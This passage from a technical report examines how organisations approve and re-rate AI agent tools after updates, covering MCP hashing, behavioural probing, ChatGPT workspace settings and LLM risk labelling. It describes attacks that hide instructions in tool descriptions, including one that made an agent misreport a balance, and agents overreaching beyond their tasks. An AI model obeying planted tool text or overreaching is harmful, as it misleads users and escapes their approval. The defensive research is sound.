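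Of the 2,004 approvals, 807 were for a reworded description or title. Binding approvals to the input schema alone would have cut the total to 1,197, but rewordings still matter because agents use descriptions to choose tools, and an attacker can hide instructions in them. Kraishan's scanner found no obvious case of this in the code of 14,353 servers, though it could have missed disguised instructions. A reasonable compromise is to clear most rewordings with software or a quick look and save full reviews for changes to the inputs.

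Ameur and colleagues reduce approvals further by asking for one only when the new schema might accept input that the old one didn't. The AWS policy check described earlier works on the same principle. Their example is Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's computer. Version 0.1.35 added an input that lets the agent choose which shell (the program that interprets commands) to use. All the old calls still worked, but a company's rules about which commands are safe may depend on the shell.

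This rule would have required 645 approvals, about half as many as binding the input schema. It offers less protection, because a publisher could change a tool's behaviour in an update that only rewords the description or narrows the inputs. Full binding would hold that update for review.

In September, Ameur and colleagues examined eight agent platforms, development kits and scanners. They found none that prompts for approval again when a tool starts to accept more inputs, though they couldn't determine how two of them, Claude Desktop and Cursor, behave. The code editor VS Code links an approval to the tool's name, so the approval still applies after the inputs change. Vercel's development kit can report changed tools, but only if the developer turns this on.

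A proposal to make MCP servers publish a hash for every tool was still open on 1 May, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), a design note from a project that already implements the idea. Platforms don't need to wait, since they can calculate the hashes themselves.

### When behaviour changes and the text does not

Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, provide real releases for testing content binding, including a pair from GitHub's MCP server. If an agent creates a repository without stating whether it should be private, version 1.3.0 makes it public and version 1.4.0 makes it private. The tool's definition changed along with the default, so its hash would change and the platform would request a new review.

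Content binding fails on DBHub, a server that connects agents to databases. Version 0.22.2 let a call change the database even in read-only mode, and version 0.22.6 blocks the same call. Kim and Kang present this as a change in behavior that the unchanged schema doesn't show. Suppose a company reviews version 0.22.6, rates the tool as read-only and stores the hash of its definition. An administrator later goes back to 0.22.2 because of an unrelated fault. The hash still matches, so the platform keeps the read-only rating, and the agent can change data without approval.

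The company could catch this by storing the version number with the hash. That works less well for publisher-hosted servers, where new code can go live without a visible version change.

Pinning a version isn't fully reliable for local servers either. Chen and colleagues had to reinstall several servers during their study, and although they used exactly the same versions, some error messages from three tools were worded differently afterward. The servers depend on a shared library without fixing its exact version, and the reinstall had apparently brought in a different one. This change was minor, but a more serious one could arrive in the same way.

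### Probing the live tool

Chen and colleagues test the tool itself. When a company first approves a tool, their system, ProbeID, generates up to 512 valid inputs from the schema and records the tool's responses, leaving out details that always vary, such as timestamps. Later, it sends a random selection of the same inputs and measures how far the new responses differ from the recorded ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the difference is too large, ProbeID refuses to use the tool.

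This kind of comparison revealed changes that were not reflected in version numbers. A tool that recommends AWS documentation had drifted by 0.10 after one day and by 1.00 after 55 days, while two other tools on the same server stayed at zero. The remaining three of the seven changed tools reported the weather, so their answers were supposed to change. None of the seven changes would have altered a sensible risk rating. A difference in responses is a reason to look at a tool, but a person still has to decide whether the difference matters.

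The more rarely a tool's new behaviour appears, the more probes it takes to detect. If a tool behaves differently on a share *p* of inputs, the chance that *m* random probes all miss the change is (1 − *p*)^*m*. For a change that affects 5% of inputs, 32 probes miss it about 19% of the time and 90 probes about 1% of the time.

In practice detection is harder than this, because the system has to allow for some difference before it refuses a tool. When Chen and colleagues tested changes that affected one input in twenty, 14 of 22 tools passed even with every available probe. They also tried a simpler setting, with at most 32 probes, which refused only three of the seven tools that had really changed. Three of the four it accepted had one recorded probe each, which was too little to judge by.

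They then tested the method by giving an agent 16 tasks after replacing tools on four servers with altered copies that sometimes returned wrong values. Without probing, the agent received wrong values in 15 tasks. With the full set of probes, this fell to nine. A stricter comparison that counted any difference reduced it to eight with far fewer probes, though they ran each setting only once in that test.

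The remaining errors came from two tools whose probes never triggered the altered behaviour. One tool did calculations on stored matrices, but every probe named a matrix that didn't exist, so the original and the altered copy returned the same error message.

For a high-risk list, the main difficulty is that probing a tool means using it. A company can't send 512 real payments to check that its payment tool still works as before. It can use a test account that it resets each time, and in experiments of this kind ProbeID detected a data store that had stopped overwriting old values and a tool that had stopped checking credentials. But if a mail tool starts sending a copy of every message to a stranger and still returns "sent", the change can't be detected from its responses.

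A company that wants to test a server may not be able to start it. More than half of the local servers in Afsar's random sample failed to start, and missing credentials explained only about a quarter of those failures.

A company can often use a much smaller test of the property the rating depends on. For a tool rated as read-only, the company can try to write to a spare database through the tool after each update or reinstall, and on a schedule if the publisher hosts the server. If the test includes the right kind of call, it would catch the return to the old DBHub version without hundreds of probes.

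## ChatGPT workspaces: what happens to actions added after the administrator's review

A ChatGPT workspace is an organisation's shared account. Each app connects it to one outside service, such as Slack or Google Drive, and administrators choose which services employees can use. OpenAI calls each tool in an app an action, and publishers keep adding new ones. One setting, which an administrator can choose without noticing, determines whether employees get a new action immediately or only after an administrator enables it.

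### Four checks before an action runs

OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes several independent checks. Suppose an employee asks ChatGPT to post a message in Slack.

1. **App access.** The workspace must have the Slack app switched on. In Enterprise and Edu workspaces, the plans for large organisations and universities, the employee's role must allow it too.
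2. **Enabled actions.** An administrator must have made "post message" available, either directly or through a rule for new actions.
3. **Provider permissions.** The employee must have connected a Slack account with a scope that covers posting and with access to the channel.
4. **Approval.** Depending on the settings, ChatGPT may stop and ask the employee first.

Passing one check doesn't pass the others. For example, approving a scope at Slack does not switch on the matching action in ChatGPT.

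The provider's permissions can therefore block a new action only if it needs a scope that nobody has approved. In June 2026, OpenAI announced Slack actions that included joining channels and uploading files, and some of the actions announced needed extra approval from a Slack administrator, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026).

Administrators can also complete this check before an action is available. For Microsoft apps, ChatGPT's permission screen includes "upcoming" actions so that an organisation can approve their permissions in advance. On Microsoft's own confirmation page, the administrator can then only accept or cancel the whole request. An administrator who accepts may have approved permissions for an action that nobody can use yet.

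### When ChatGPT asks the user

OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four approval settings.

| Setting | Reading data | Making changes |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Asks | Asks |
| Allow read actions | Runs | Asks |
| Allow low-risk actions | Runs if low-risk | Runs if low-risk, otherwise may ask or refuse |
| Allow all actions | Runs | Runs |

"Allow low-risk actions" applies unless another policy overrides it. The standard workspace-wide menu doesn't include "Allow all actions", but an administrator may be able to choose it for a single app.

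An action may need extra review if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be difficult to undo. OpenAI's examples include sending a message, creating or deleting a file, changing who has access to something, making a purchase and sharing health or financial details. As with the similar criteria described earlier, an action that only reads data can count as higher-risk if it exposes something sensitive.

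How ChatGPT treats a large but ordinary-looking read is less clear. When OpenAI introduced these settings on 8 June, it called the default "Important actions". The release notes say this default lets ChatGPT read from apps automatically but makes it ask before actions that may expose sensitive information. A bulk download of customer records fits both descriptions.

OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (June 2026) is also inconsistent. It states in one passage that ChatGPT requires confirmation for every external write action, but in another it describes settings that require confirmation only for important ones. Administrators should follow the setting in force in their own workspace.

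### The three rules for new actions

Where an app supports it, administrators can choose one of three rules for actions that the publisher adds later:

- **Enable all new actions.**
- **Only enable new read actions.**
- **Disable new actions.** An administrator must review and enable each one by hand.

The last rule affects only later additions, so it doesn't switch off anything that is already on.

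An administrator may set the rule without opening this menu, because the tick boxes for existing actions also set it. According to the whitepaper, selecting "Read actions" enables all the app's current read actions and automatically enables future ones. Selecting both "Read actions" and "Write actions" automatically enables every future action. An administrator who checks eight harmless read actions and then ticks "Read" therefore also approves any read actions added later.

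To approve only the actions that exist today, an administrator should tick the boxes first and then set the rule to "Disable new actions". Administrators can also expand each group and choose actions individually, but they should still check the rule afterwards.

Administrators can no longer safely assume that new actions start switched off in an app set up with the tick boxes. Those who remember OpenAI's earlier notices could reasonably think that they always do. In November 2025 OpenAI introduced controls for custom connections that left new actions off until an administrator approved them. In March 2026 it announced new actions for Microsoft, Google, Box, Notion and other apps, again disabled by default.

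### Following one new action through the rules

Suppose a company uses a customer records app with four write actions and eight read actions. The read actions look up one customer at a time or return a short page of search results. The administrator reviews and enables all twelve actions. Two months later, the publisher adds an action called "export all records" and labels it as a read action.

| Rule | Export labelled read | Export labelled write |
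|---|---|---|
| Enable all new actions | Available | Available |
| Only enable new read actions | Available | Off |
| Disable new actions | Off until an administrator enables it | Off until an administrator enables it |

When the new action is labeled as a read, "Only enable new read actions" gives no more protection than "Enable all new actions". Both settings make a 13th action available, and it can fetch the entire customer list in one call. Only "Disable new actions" limits the app to the 12 actions the company reviewed.

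The approval setting then determines whether ChatGPT asks for approval before the read. It asks under "Always ask", but not under "Allow read actions" or "Allow all actions". Under "Allow low-risk actions", it asks only if it recognises that this read exposes sensitive information.

The provider's permissions may not help either. The "read records" scope could already cover the export, because the export returns only records the employee could look up one at a time. But the export is more dangerous than single lookups, because an agent with the "lethal trifecta" described earlier could use it to collect every record in one step.

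The read label isn't necessarily a mistake. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* tell developers to label a tool read-only if it retrieves data without modifying anything, but not if it saves a file or starts a background job. An export that returns the records directly is therefore a read. An export that prepares a file for download is a write. The company loses the same data in either case, yet under "Only enable new read actions" the technical difference could decide whether an administrator sees the action first. (ChatGPT's "Read" and "Write" groups presumably follow the publisher's label.)

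"Only enable new read actions" makes sense for an app whose data the company would be willing to show everyone in the workspace, such as a public product catalogue. "Disable new actions" is the better choice for customer, payroll or medical records. Reviewing the new actions should be manageable. The servers that Ameur and colleagues studied gained about 1.5 tools per release. If ChatGPT apps grow at a similar rate, a company with 20 apps, each with one release a month, would have about 30 new actions to review a month.

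OpenAI made a similar assumption about reading in 2023, when it introduced custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people set up for a particular task. A developer who connected one to an outside service could mark each operation with a flag called "isConsequential". If the flag was true, ChatGPT asked the user every time. If it was false, the user could choose "always allow" to skip later prompts. When the developer left the flag out, ChatGPT treated GET requests, the usual way to fetch data over the web, as not consequential and all other requests as consequential. Users could therefore have chosen "always allow" for an unlabelled export that used GET. OpenAI is now replacing custom GPTs with plugins, which package apps with reusable instructions. According to the release notes, the standard retirement date for affected Enterprise workspaces is 11 December 2026.

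### What OpenAI checks before a public app changes

Publishers submit their apps to OpenAI's public directory as part of a plugin. They must set three MCP annotations (read-only, destructive and open-world) to true or false on every tool, so apps in the directory shouldn't have the blank annotations found on roughly half of tools elsewhere.

OpenAI also defines "destructive" more broadly than MCP does, including irreversible messages and transactions, which makes the label more useful as a risk rating. Its open-world label is less helpful for spotting hostile content. A tool confined to a private account may count as closed-world, so a publisher could label a mailbox search closed-world even though strangers wrote many of the messages.

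Developers no longer have to justify their labels in writing, and they can appeal if OpenAI's automated review flags a label. The guidelines also forbid publishers from avoiding review by adding new operations behind one general "run operation" tool. Each operation the model can call must be a separate tool with its own description and labels.

OpenAI used to be stricter about changes after publication. A developer in the forum thread *Widget uri versioning and app resubmission* quotes the old rule, under which OpenAI locked tool names, signatures and descriptions "for safety" until it had approved a resubmission. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, jbrodriguez reports that ChatGPT kept using an old tool description after jbrodriguez had changed it. The advice in the thread was to create a new version, submit it for review and publish it after approval.

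Publishers no longer have to do that for tools. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, OpenAI scans each published server daily, and changes go live once they pass automated checks. Publishers still need to submit a new version to change the plugin's listing or its bundled instructions. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* gives the rules for each kind of tool change:

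- **New tools** become available after they pass the checks.
- **Changed tools** keep their old definition until the new one passes.
- **Deleted tools** disappear as soon as a scan detects the deletion.

If a check doesn't finish, the update stays on hold even if the check has found no problem so far. A publisher who disagrees with a finding can appeal to OpenAI's review team, but automatic updates pause during the appeal.

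In the customer-records example, the publisher could add "export all records" on Monday and OpenAI's scan could find it by Tuesday. If the action passes and the workspace enables new read actions automatically, employees can use it without anyone at OpenAI or the company reviewing it. The automated checks may be good at finding malicious instructions or a false label, but they can't determine whether this company would want an agent to download its whole customer list.

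### Changes that the rule for new actions misses

"Disable new actions" applies only when the publisher adds an action. The publisher could also change an existing one, for example by adding an optional input that lets "search records" return all results at once instead of 20 at a time. That action is already on, and its name would stay the same. Once the new definition passes OpenAI's checks, it automatically replaces the old one. OpenAI describes no step in which a workspace administrator approves the replacement.

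A publisher may be able to change what an action does without changing its definition. OpenAI stores the approved definition but not the server's code, and calls go to the live server. OpenAI warns in its guidance that "server changes take effect before a scan can discover or approve them". As with DBHub in the previous section, comparing definitions won't reveal the new behaviour, and here the customer can't pin a version.

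Some apps don't offer controls for individual or new actions. Administrators can only decide who may use such an app, so they should base that decision on the most dangerous action it can take and on what the publisher might plausibly add.

The whitepaper advises organisations to govern ChatGPT apps and Codex separately, because ChatGPT's controls for custom MCP connections don't directly apply to Codex's command-line or code-editor versions.

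### Custom servers: a frozen list that someone has to refresh

A company can connect its own MCP server, or someone else's, without going through the public directory. OpenAI doesn't verify these servers, but it restricts changes to their tool lists more than it does for public apps. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT saves a "frozen" snapshot of the tools and their inputs when an administrator approves the connection. Later changes to the list don't take effect until an administrator presses "Refresh" and publishes the update.

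In Enterprise and Edu workspaces, "Refresh" leaves new actions off and shows changes to existing ones as a comparison of old and new text, so an administrator would see a new input on "search records". But since November 2025, a modified action keeps its previous state, so one that was on stays on unless the administrator turns it off.

OpenAI doesn't notify administrators when a custom app needs review. If the publisher makes an incompatible change, calls may start to fail, and the employee sees an error message with no instruction to contact an administrator. A compatible change may go unnoticed for months. A company should schedule refreshes and ask the server's developers to announce releases. Even then, the snapshot doesn't cover the server's code.

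### Workspace Agents follow their builder's settings

A Workspace Agent is an agent that one employee builds in ChatGPT and others can use, for example to prepare a weekly sales report. The builder, rather than the workspace's approval setting, determines when the agent asks for permission. The builder also chooses which app actions the agent can use, within the limits administrators have set for the workspace.

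According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), actions that can write require human approval by default, but builders can change this. The default might not stop "export all records", because that action is labeled as a read. The "Disable new actions" setting should still keep the agent from using it, if the agent can use only actions enabled in the workspace.

The risk is greater when people use the agent in Slack. Slack can't pause a run while each person signs in, so the agent generally works through a shared account or one that its builder connected. The provider's permissions then apply to that account instead of the person asking, so an export would contain everything the account can access, which may be far more than that person could open.

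OpenAI recommends that administrators decide before launch whether they need to review new actions. Administrators can also use OpenAI's Compliance API to retrieve every agent's full configuration and a log of changes to it, which would let them look for builders who have turned approvals off.

### Limits on what an action may receive

Administrators can use parameter constraints to restrict the values that ChatGPT sends to an action. The whitepaper gives the example of an email action whose "to" field accepts only addresses in an approved domain. Other constraints limit file sharing to the company's own domain, or GitHub requests to the company's own code repositories. ChatGPT receives the constraints in advance, so it can explain why a request isn't possible and suggest one that is.

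Administrators can set constraints for the whole workspace, and builders can set them for a single agent. For routine work, these constraints are more dependable than a confirmation prompt, because a tired employee can't click past them.

A constraint still covers only the inputs its author knew about. If the publisher adds a "bcc" field to the email action, a rule for the "to" field may not restrict "bcc". And if an action such as "export all records" has no inputs, the administrator can't constrain it and has to either allow it in full or switch it off.

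### How Microsoft's default compares

Microsoft's Power Platform, a system for building business apps, automated workflows and agents, has connectors that do the same job as ChatGPT's apps. Its older data policies let administrators allow or deny each action in a connector and choose whether to allow actions added later. michev.info's *Power platform DLP gets advanced granular controls* shows "Allow new connector actions" as the default. Unlike ChatGPT's settings, these policies could not allow only new read actions, so an administrator who kept the default also allowed every new write action.

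In ChatGPT, new actions on a custom server have to wait for an administrator, while Microsoft's older policies didn't let administrators configure individual actions on custom connectors.

Microsoft has since moved to a stricter default. Its Advanced Connector Policies became generally available on 4 June 2026, according to Collab365's *Microsoft tightens connector rules across Power Platform environments*. According to a Microsoft notice republished by itelio, the policies block all certified connectors and actions unless an administrator has added them. The policies can also block MCP servers, and Power Platform enforces them both while an agent is being built and when it runs.

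If a Power Platform connector gained an "export all records" action under the new policy, the action should stay blocked whether its publisher labeled it a read or a write. A company still on an older policy should check which default that policy uses, because an administrator may have accepted the default years before anyone connected an agent.

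## Labelling tools with a language model and letting users set the rules

A company whose agents use many apps may gain dozens of new tools a month, and somebody has to rate each one. A language model could draft the ratings from the tools' descriptions, and the people who use the agent could decide which kinds of action need their approval. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a system built on these two ideas and tests them separately. With the model's labels, about one in seven forbidden tools got through. People who set their own rules stopped fewer unwanted actions than people who approved every action one at a time.

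### From a description to a rule

Yan's program is a proxy that sits between the agent and an MCP server. When the agent discovers the server's tools, the proxy sends each tool's name, description and input schema to a language model (Claude Sonnet 5), with written definitions of the labels. The model returns three kinds of label:

- **Action type:** what the tool can do, such as read, create, modify, delete, send, spend or execute. A tool can have several.
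- **Data sensitivity:** whether it handles health, financial, location, identity or personal-communication data.
- **Externality:** whether it affects only the user's own environment, or also other people, money or the physical world.

The data labels add information that MCP's own annotations lack. But no label indicates whether an action is reversible, so moving an email to the trash and permanently deleting a file are both labelled "delete".

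The proxy stores the labels and looks them up whenever the agent calls the tool. Each label can have a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never", and the proxy applies the strictest matching rule. For example, a tool that emails invoices would have the labels "send" and "financial data". If the user allows sending but has set financial data to "never", the proxy blocks the call. It asks the user when no rule matches, when the model fails to return a valid answer, or when the model's stated confidence is below 0.6.

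The model never sees the arguments of a call, so it can't tell a routine email from a mass mailing.

### The test against human labels

Three people labelled 120 tools that Yan had picked from a collection of 538. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the model would probably do better on an ordinary collection. The three people agreed closely, but they saw only the text that the model saw, and nobody ran the tools or read their code. If a description doesn't mention that a tool deletes files, the people and the model can agree on the same wrong label.

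Yan used 20 of the tools to refine the model's instructions, then tested the model on the other 100. It matched all the action labels people had assigned for 69.0% of those tools (exact-set agreement). For 90.0%, it matched the main action, whether or not the secondary labels also matched (main-action agreement).

For a high-risk list, exact-set agreement is a better guide to whether the rules will work than agreement on the main action. For example, people would label a tool "modify" and "send" if it archived a project and emailed the team. If the model returned only "modify", it would have the main action right, but a rule against sending wouldn't stop the tool. However, exact-set agreement also penalises the model for a harmless extra label.

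Yan compared the model with three simpler methods on all 120 tools.

| Method | Exact set | Main action |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| Keywords in the name or description | 43.3% | 78.3% |
| A broad scope (read, write or admin), expanded into action labels | 16.7% | 75.8% |
| Labels copied from the most similar tool | 43.3% | 45.8% |

The model's 72.5% is slightly inflated because it includes the 20 tools that Yan used for refinement, and the model got 18 of those exactly right. The model still did much better than the other methods at finding every action a tool can take. Keyword matching finds a tool's main action reasonably well and costs almost nothing to run.

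On the 100 unseen tools, the model agreed with people 86.9% of the time on externality but only 77.8% of the time on data sensitivity. This is a weakness for companies worried about agents reading confidential files, because the data sensitivity label may be the only one that marks a tool that reads them as risky.

Models can also read a tool's source code. Yao and colleagues had two models from different companies use the code to decide whether tools were destructive, and a third model settled disagreements. People agreed with the result on 51 of the 56 tools they were sure about. In the other five cases, the models called a reversible or harmless action destructive, which is the safer mistake. The better result may not be due to the code, because this yes-or-no question was easier. Customers also often can't get the code for tools that a publisher hosts.

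### What the errors mean for 50 forbidden tools

To measure the effects of labelling errors, Yan simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The rules missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped and stopped 4% of the tools they should have let through. When the proxy sent uncertain cases to the user, misses fell to 11%, but unnecessary interruptions rose to 7%.

Here is what those rates would mean for a company with 250 tools, of which it wants to forbid 50.

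| | "Never" rules alone | Uncertain cases go to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden tools that get through | 7 | 5 or 6 |
| Permitted tools stopped or questioned | 8 | 14 |

Asking about uncertain cases helps so little because the model was usually confident, even when it was wrong. Only three of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold.

Even a short list of forbidden tools isn't safe. If each tool has a 14% chance of getting through and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of five gets through is 1 − 0.86^5, or 53%.

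The classifier also saves less work than you might expect from its accuracy. In the example, the "never" rules block 43 of the 50 forbidden tools, along with eight harmless ones. The other seven forbidden tools are among the remaining 199, so a reviewer has to read all 199 descriptions to be sure of finding them. Yan concludes that the classifier is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. It seems more useful for sorting new tools so that a person sees the likely dangerous ones first.

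### One tool, several labels

Yan also ran the classifier ten times on each of 20 tools, ten difficult and ten clear. The clear tools got the same labels every time. Among the difficult ones, the action label varied between runs for five tools, the externality label for five and the data label for four. Yan chose these ten for their difficulty, so the results don't give an overall error rate. But if ten of a company's 50 forbidden tools were this hard to classify, about five might change labels on another run.

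Storing the labels only hides this problem. The proxy keeps whichever label the model gives first, so two employees who connect the same server on different days could get different protection.

Running the model several times and keeping the strictest label would reduce misses caused by random errors. If the model labels a forbidden tool correctly in eight runs out of ten, a single run misses it 20% of the time, but three independent runs all miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Repeated runs don't help with a tool that the model mislabels every time, and they produce more false alarms.

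Another option is to compare ratings from different models. *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026) has three models each rate a tool from 1 to 5 and accepts the rating directly only if all three agree.

Evidence from a different task suggests that an unstable label is a useful sign that a tool needs a human reviewer for some models but not for others. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had seven open models classify the same texts ten times. For some models, the labels changed more often on texts that people disagreed about. For others, including both Gemma 3 models, there was no clear difference. A company would have to check this for the model it uses.

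Some disagreements about a tool's risk can't be settled from its description. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, had two people rate tools by hand and took the higher rating whenever they differed. They disagreed, for example, about a tool for updating calendar events, because an event might be a legal deadline and only the customer knows whether its calendar contains any.

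### Three ways to supervise an agent

For the user experiment, Yan recruited 113 US adults who don't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of errands and travel. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks. The other seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass and reading the user's private messages. Yan calls these overreach. Yan had assigned every action to its category in advance, so classifier errors didn't affect the results.

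Michael and Roesner's survey *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) covers 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. According to Yan, it found that users often have to choose between repeated approvals and automated review they can't inspect. Yan tested both against standing rules.

| Design | People | Who decides | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 34 | The user, for all 18 actions | 18.0 | 59.6% |
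| Automated review | 44 | A model allows 8 actions and refers 10 to the user | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Standing rules | 35 | The user's own rules, set beforehand | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People in the standing-rules group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

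After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons. Most necessary actions went ahead under all three designs.

The rules reduced the number of prompts but may not have reduced the time spent on decisions. Participants using the rules spent an average of 129 seconds, including setup, compared with 142 seconds for people who approved everything, and the difference could be due to chance.

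### Why the rules blocked less

Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories. Most of the rules therefore only postponed the user's decision.

| Rule | Overreach actions covered | Went ahead | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |

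This explains why the rules added little protection, but not why they did worse than having no rules. The additional losses came from how people answered the prompts. They approved 66.8% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group asked to approve every action. At that lower rate, about 80 of the 199 prompted actions would have gone ahead instead of 133. Adding the 15 that went ahead automatically gives 95 out of 245, so the standing rules would have blocked about 61%, slightly more than asking about every action did.

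Yan's data can't show why people approved more. Approval fatigue is an unlikely cause, because this group saw fewer prompts than the people who approved everything. The number of prompts doesn't explain it either, since the automated-review group saw about as many and approved only 46.1%. The instructions may have mattered. The automated-review group knew that the assistant asked when it was unsure, so a prompt was a kind of warning. Under an "ask" rule, a prompt meant only that the action fell into a certain category, and some people may have felt that writing the rule had already dealt with the risk.

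People also went against their own earlier answers. Before the simulation, they answered questions about similar actions. Of the overreach prompts, 56 concerned something the person had said the assistant should never do, and people approved 24 of these.

Choosing "never" more often would also have blocked actions that users needed, because the same category covered both the airport ride the user needed and the lounge pass nobody had requested. The "never" rules blocked 31 overreaching actions and 11 necessary ones. For private information, "never" would not have blocked anything necessary, since no task in the simulation required it. Only ten of the 35 people chose "never" for that category, but people had no way to know that the assistant wouldn't need the information.

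### How much weight the experiment can bear

Overreach here means going beyond the assigned task, which people sometimes welcome. One of the seven actions was calling the airport to confirm the user's flight, and nearly everyone who was asked approved it. Without that action, the approval rates are 32% for approving everything, 40% for automated review and 61% for standing rules, so the gap remains.

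The assignment of participants is a bigger concern. Yan first assigned people to the three designs at random, then recruited more people for the standing rules group alone because it was small. Of its 35 members, 19 came from this later round. Among the original participants alone, standing rules blocked 25.0 points less overreach than approving everything, so the result doesn't depend on the later recruits.

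However, that means only 16 of the 94 participants had standing rules. If each participant had been equally likely to get each design, a group that small would occur less than once in a thousand. The odds may have been unequal, or more people may have given up during the rule setup, in which case those who stayed might differ from the people in the other groups.

The simulation also involved no real money or data and took about 11 minutes, so it can't show whether people improve their rules after a bad experience. Because it compared whole designs, a result against four broad categories doesn't rule out better results with narrower rules.

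Some evidence suggests that people find narrower questions easier to settle. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 203 people whether an assistant could share particular pieces of data for particular tasks. Participants answered "always" 33.8% of the time and "never" 10.7%, so they settled about 45% of the questions in advance, compared with 19% of the rules in Yan's experiment. The share of "always" answers ranged from 55.6% for entertainment to 22.2% for finance.

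These decisions were often too generous. When people wrongly believed that a task needed a piece of data, they shared it 78.2% of the time. Wu and colleagues also built a model that predicted people's choices with 85.1% accuracy. Such a model could spare users many prompts, but its accuracy doesn't show that the approvals it predicts are wise.

Yan suggests building narrow rules from a user's past approvals. If a user keeps approving messages to one recipient, the system could offer a rule that allows only that recipient. ConLeash, the system in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), similarly reuses an approval only within set limits on the tool and its arguments.

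### RATION: rules from past runs and the user's request

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed at the AI company Perplexity with two universities. The system writes a new policy for each task from two sources, rather than asking users for general rules.

One source of rules is the user's request. For example, a language model extracts a permitted recipient and a limit of two emails from "Email the report to Alice, using at most two messages".

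The other is the record of agents' past runs on similar tasks. The agent may use only the tools that appeared in those runs. It also has limits on its total calls, on calls that change something or contact outsiders, and on the amount of text it processes. Each limit is the 95th percentile of the past runs, which is the second-highest value when there are 20 runs.

An ordinary program, not a language model, then checks every call. It blocks calls that break a limit in the request or use an unlisted tool. If the agent exceeds one of the totals, the program holds the call, prompts the agent to reconsider, and raises that limit by half.

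Du and colleagues tested RATION on four benchmarks in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads. On the hardest one, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 38.7% to 16.5%. On the other three, it fell from about half or more to at most 1.4%, and agents completed nearly as many ordinary tasks as before.

Most of the protection came from the limits that users stated in their requests. In the telecom part of the hardest benchmark, these limits cut successful attacks from 42.3% to 14.7%. Adding the list of previously used tools reduced this to 6.4%, and the limits on totals made no further difference there. This fits well with Yan's experiment, because people may avoid firm rules on a settings page but still state firm limits when they describe a job. However, the benchmark's requests did not come from real use.

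RATION's tool list has the advantage of blocking a new tool for every familiar kind of task without anyone having to classify it, because the tool doesn't appear in any past run. But if a request doesn't match any familiar kind, RATION permits every available tool and applies the loosest limits, and an unusual request may well be the one that needs a new tool. RATION also keeps an old tool on the list after its effect has changed.

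A blocked tool can't build up a record, either. Du and colleagues tried filling such gaps with invented requests. This barely affected security, but the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed on one benchmark fell from 80.0% to 48.3%.

### Classifying a tool again after an update

Nobody appears to have published a test that runs a language-model classifier on a tool before and after an update and checks whether the label changes when it should. Yan's repeated runs used the same text each time, but two other experiments come close to such a test.

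When Du and colleagues let attackers refine their attacks against RATION over many attempts, the success rate in the telecom tests rose from 6.4% to as much as 15.7%. Every attack that succeeded this way had altered a tool's description. In one case, the attacker added a false rule to a billing tool's description that amounts must be rounded up. The agent looked up the right customer, received a balance of $75.89 and reported $80.00. RATION didn't block this because both the tool and the call were permitted. When the researchers restored the trusted descriptions before each run, the success rate fell to 1.2%. Restoring descriptions, like content binding, stops unapproved edits, but somebody still has to assess genuine updates.

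Ameur and colleagues tested a simple labeller on real updates. It matches the names of a tool's inputs against a set of patterns to guess which ones control what an action affects, where data goes or how a command runs. A quarter of the inputs it flagged were false positives, and it missed at least 40% of those it should have flagged. In a staged example, a deployment tool that had accepted only the test environment began to accept others. The labeller missed the change because the input was called "env", which matched none of its patterns.

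A language model might interpret "env" correctly, but it could still miss updates because its categories are too broad. Even a perfect classifier would label Desktop Commander's command tool "execute" both before and after the update that added the choice of shell described earlier. A classifier has a better chance of catching an update to Firecrawl, a tool for collecting web pages. The update added an input for a webhook, an address where Firecrawl can send a notice or results, so the correct label should change from "read" to "read" and "send".

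Ameur and colleagues' data would make a good test because it includes at least 76 confirmed updates that added or widened an input of this kind without breaking old calls. A researcher could classify both versions of each tool several times and count how often the label becomes stricter after the update. Repeated runs on the same version would show how often the label changes without an update, which matters because the labels for half of Yan's difficult tools changed in this way.

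In the meantime, a company can rerun the classifier only when a tool's text changes, let it raise ratings automatically, and require a person to lower them. This prevents one mistakenly low rating from removing an approval requirement, but it also makes ratings rise over time. If each run has a 10% chance of rating a harmless tool too strictly, the tool has a 57% chance of getting at least one such rating in eight updates. A person therefore has to review raised ratings too, or users will get more and more approval prompts for harmless actions.

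## Access reviews and change approval: what the evidence shows

A company can re-rate its tools on fixed dates, such as once a quarter, or whenever something changes. Organisations already check employees' access to systems on a schedule and assess software changes as they come up. Most of the research on these practices didn't involve AI agents, so only some of it applies to a list of high-risk actions.

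### How unneeded permissions build up

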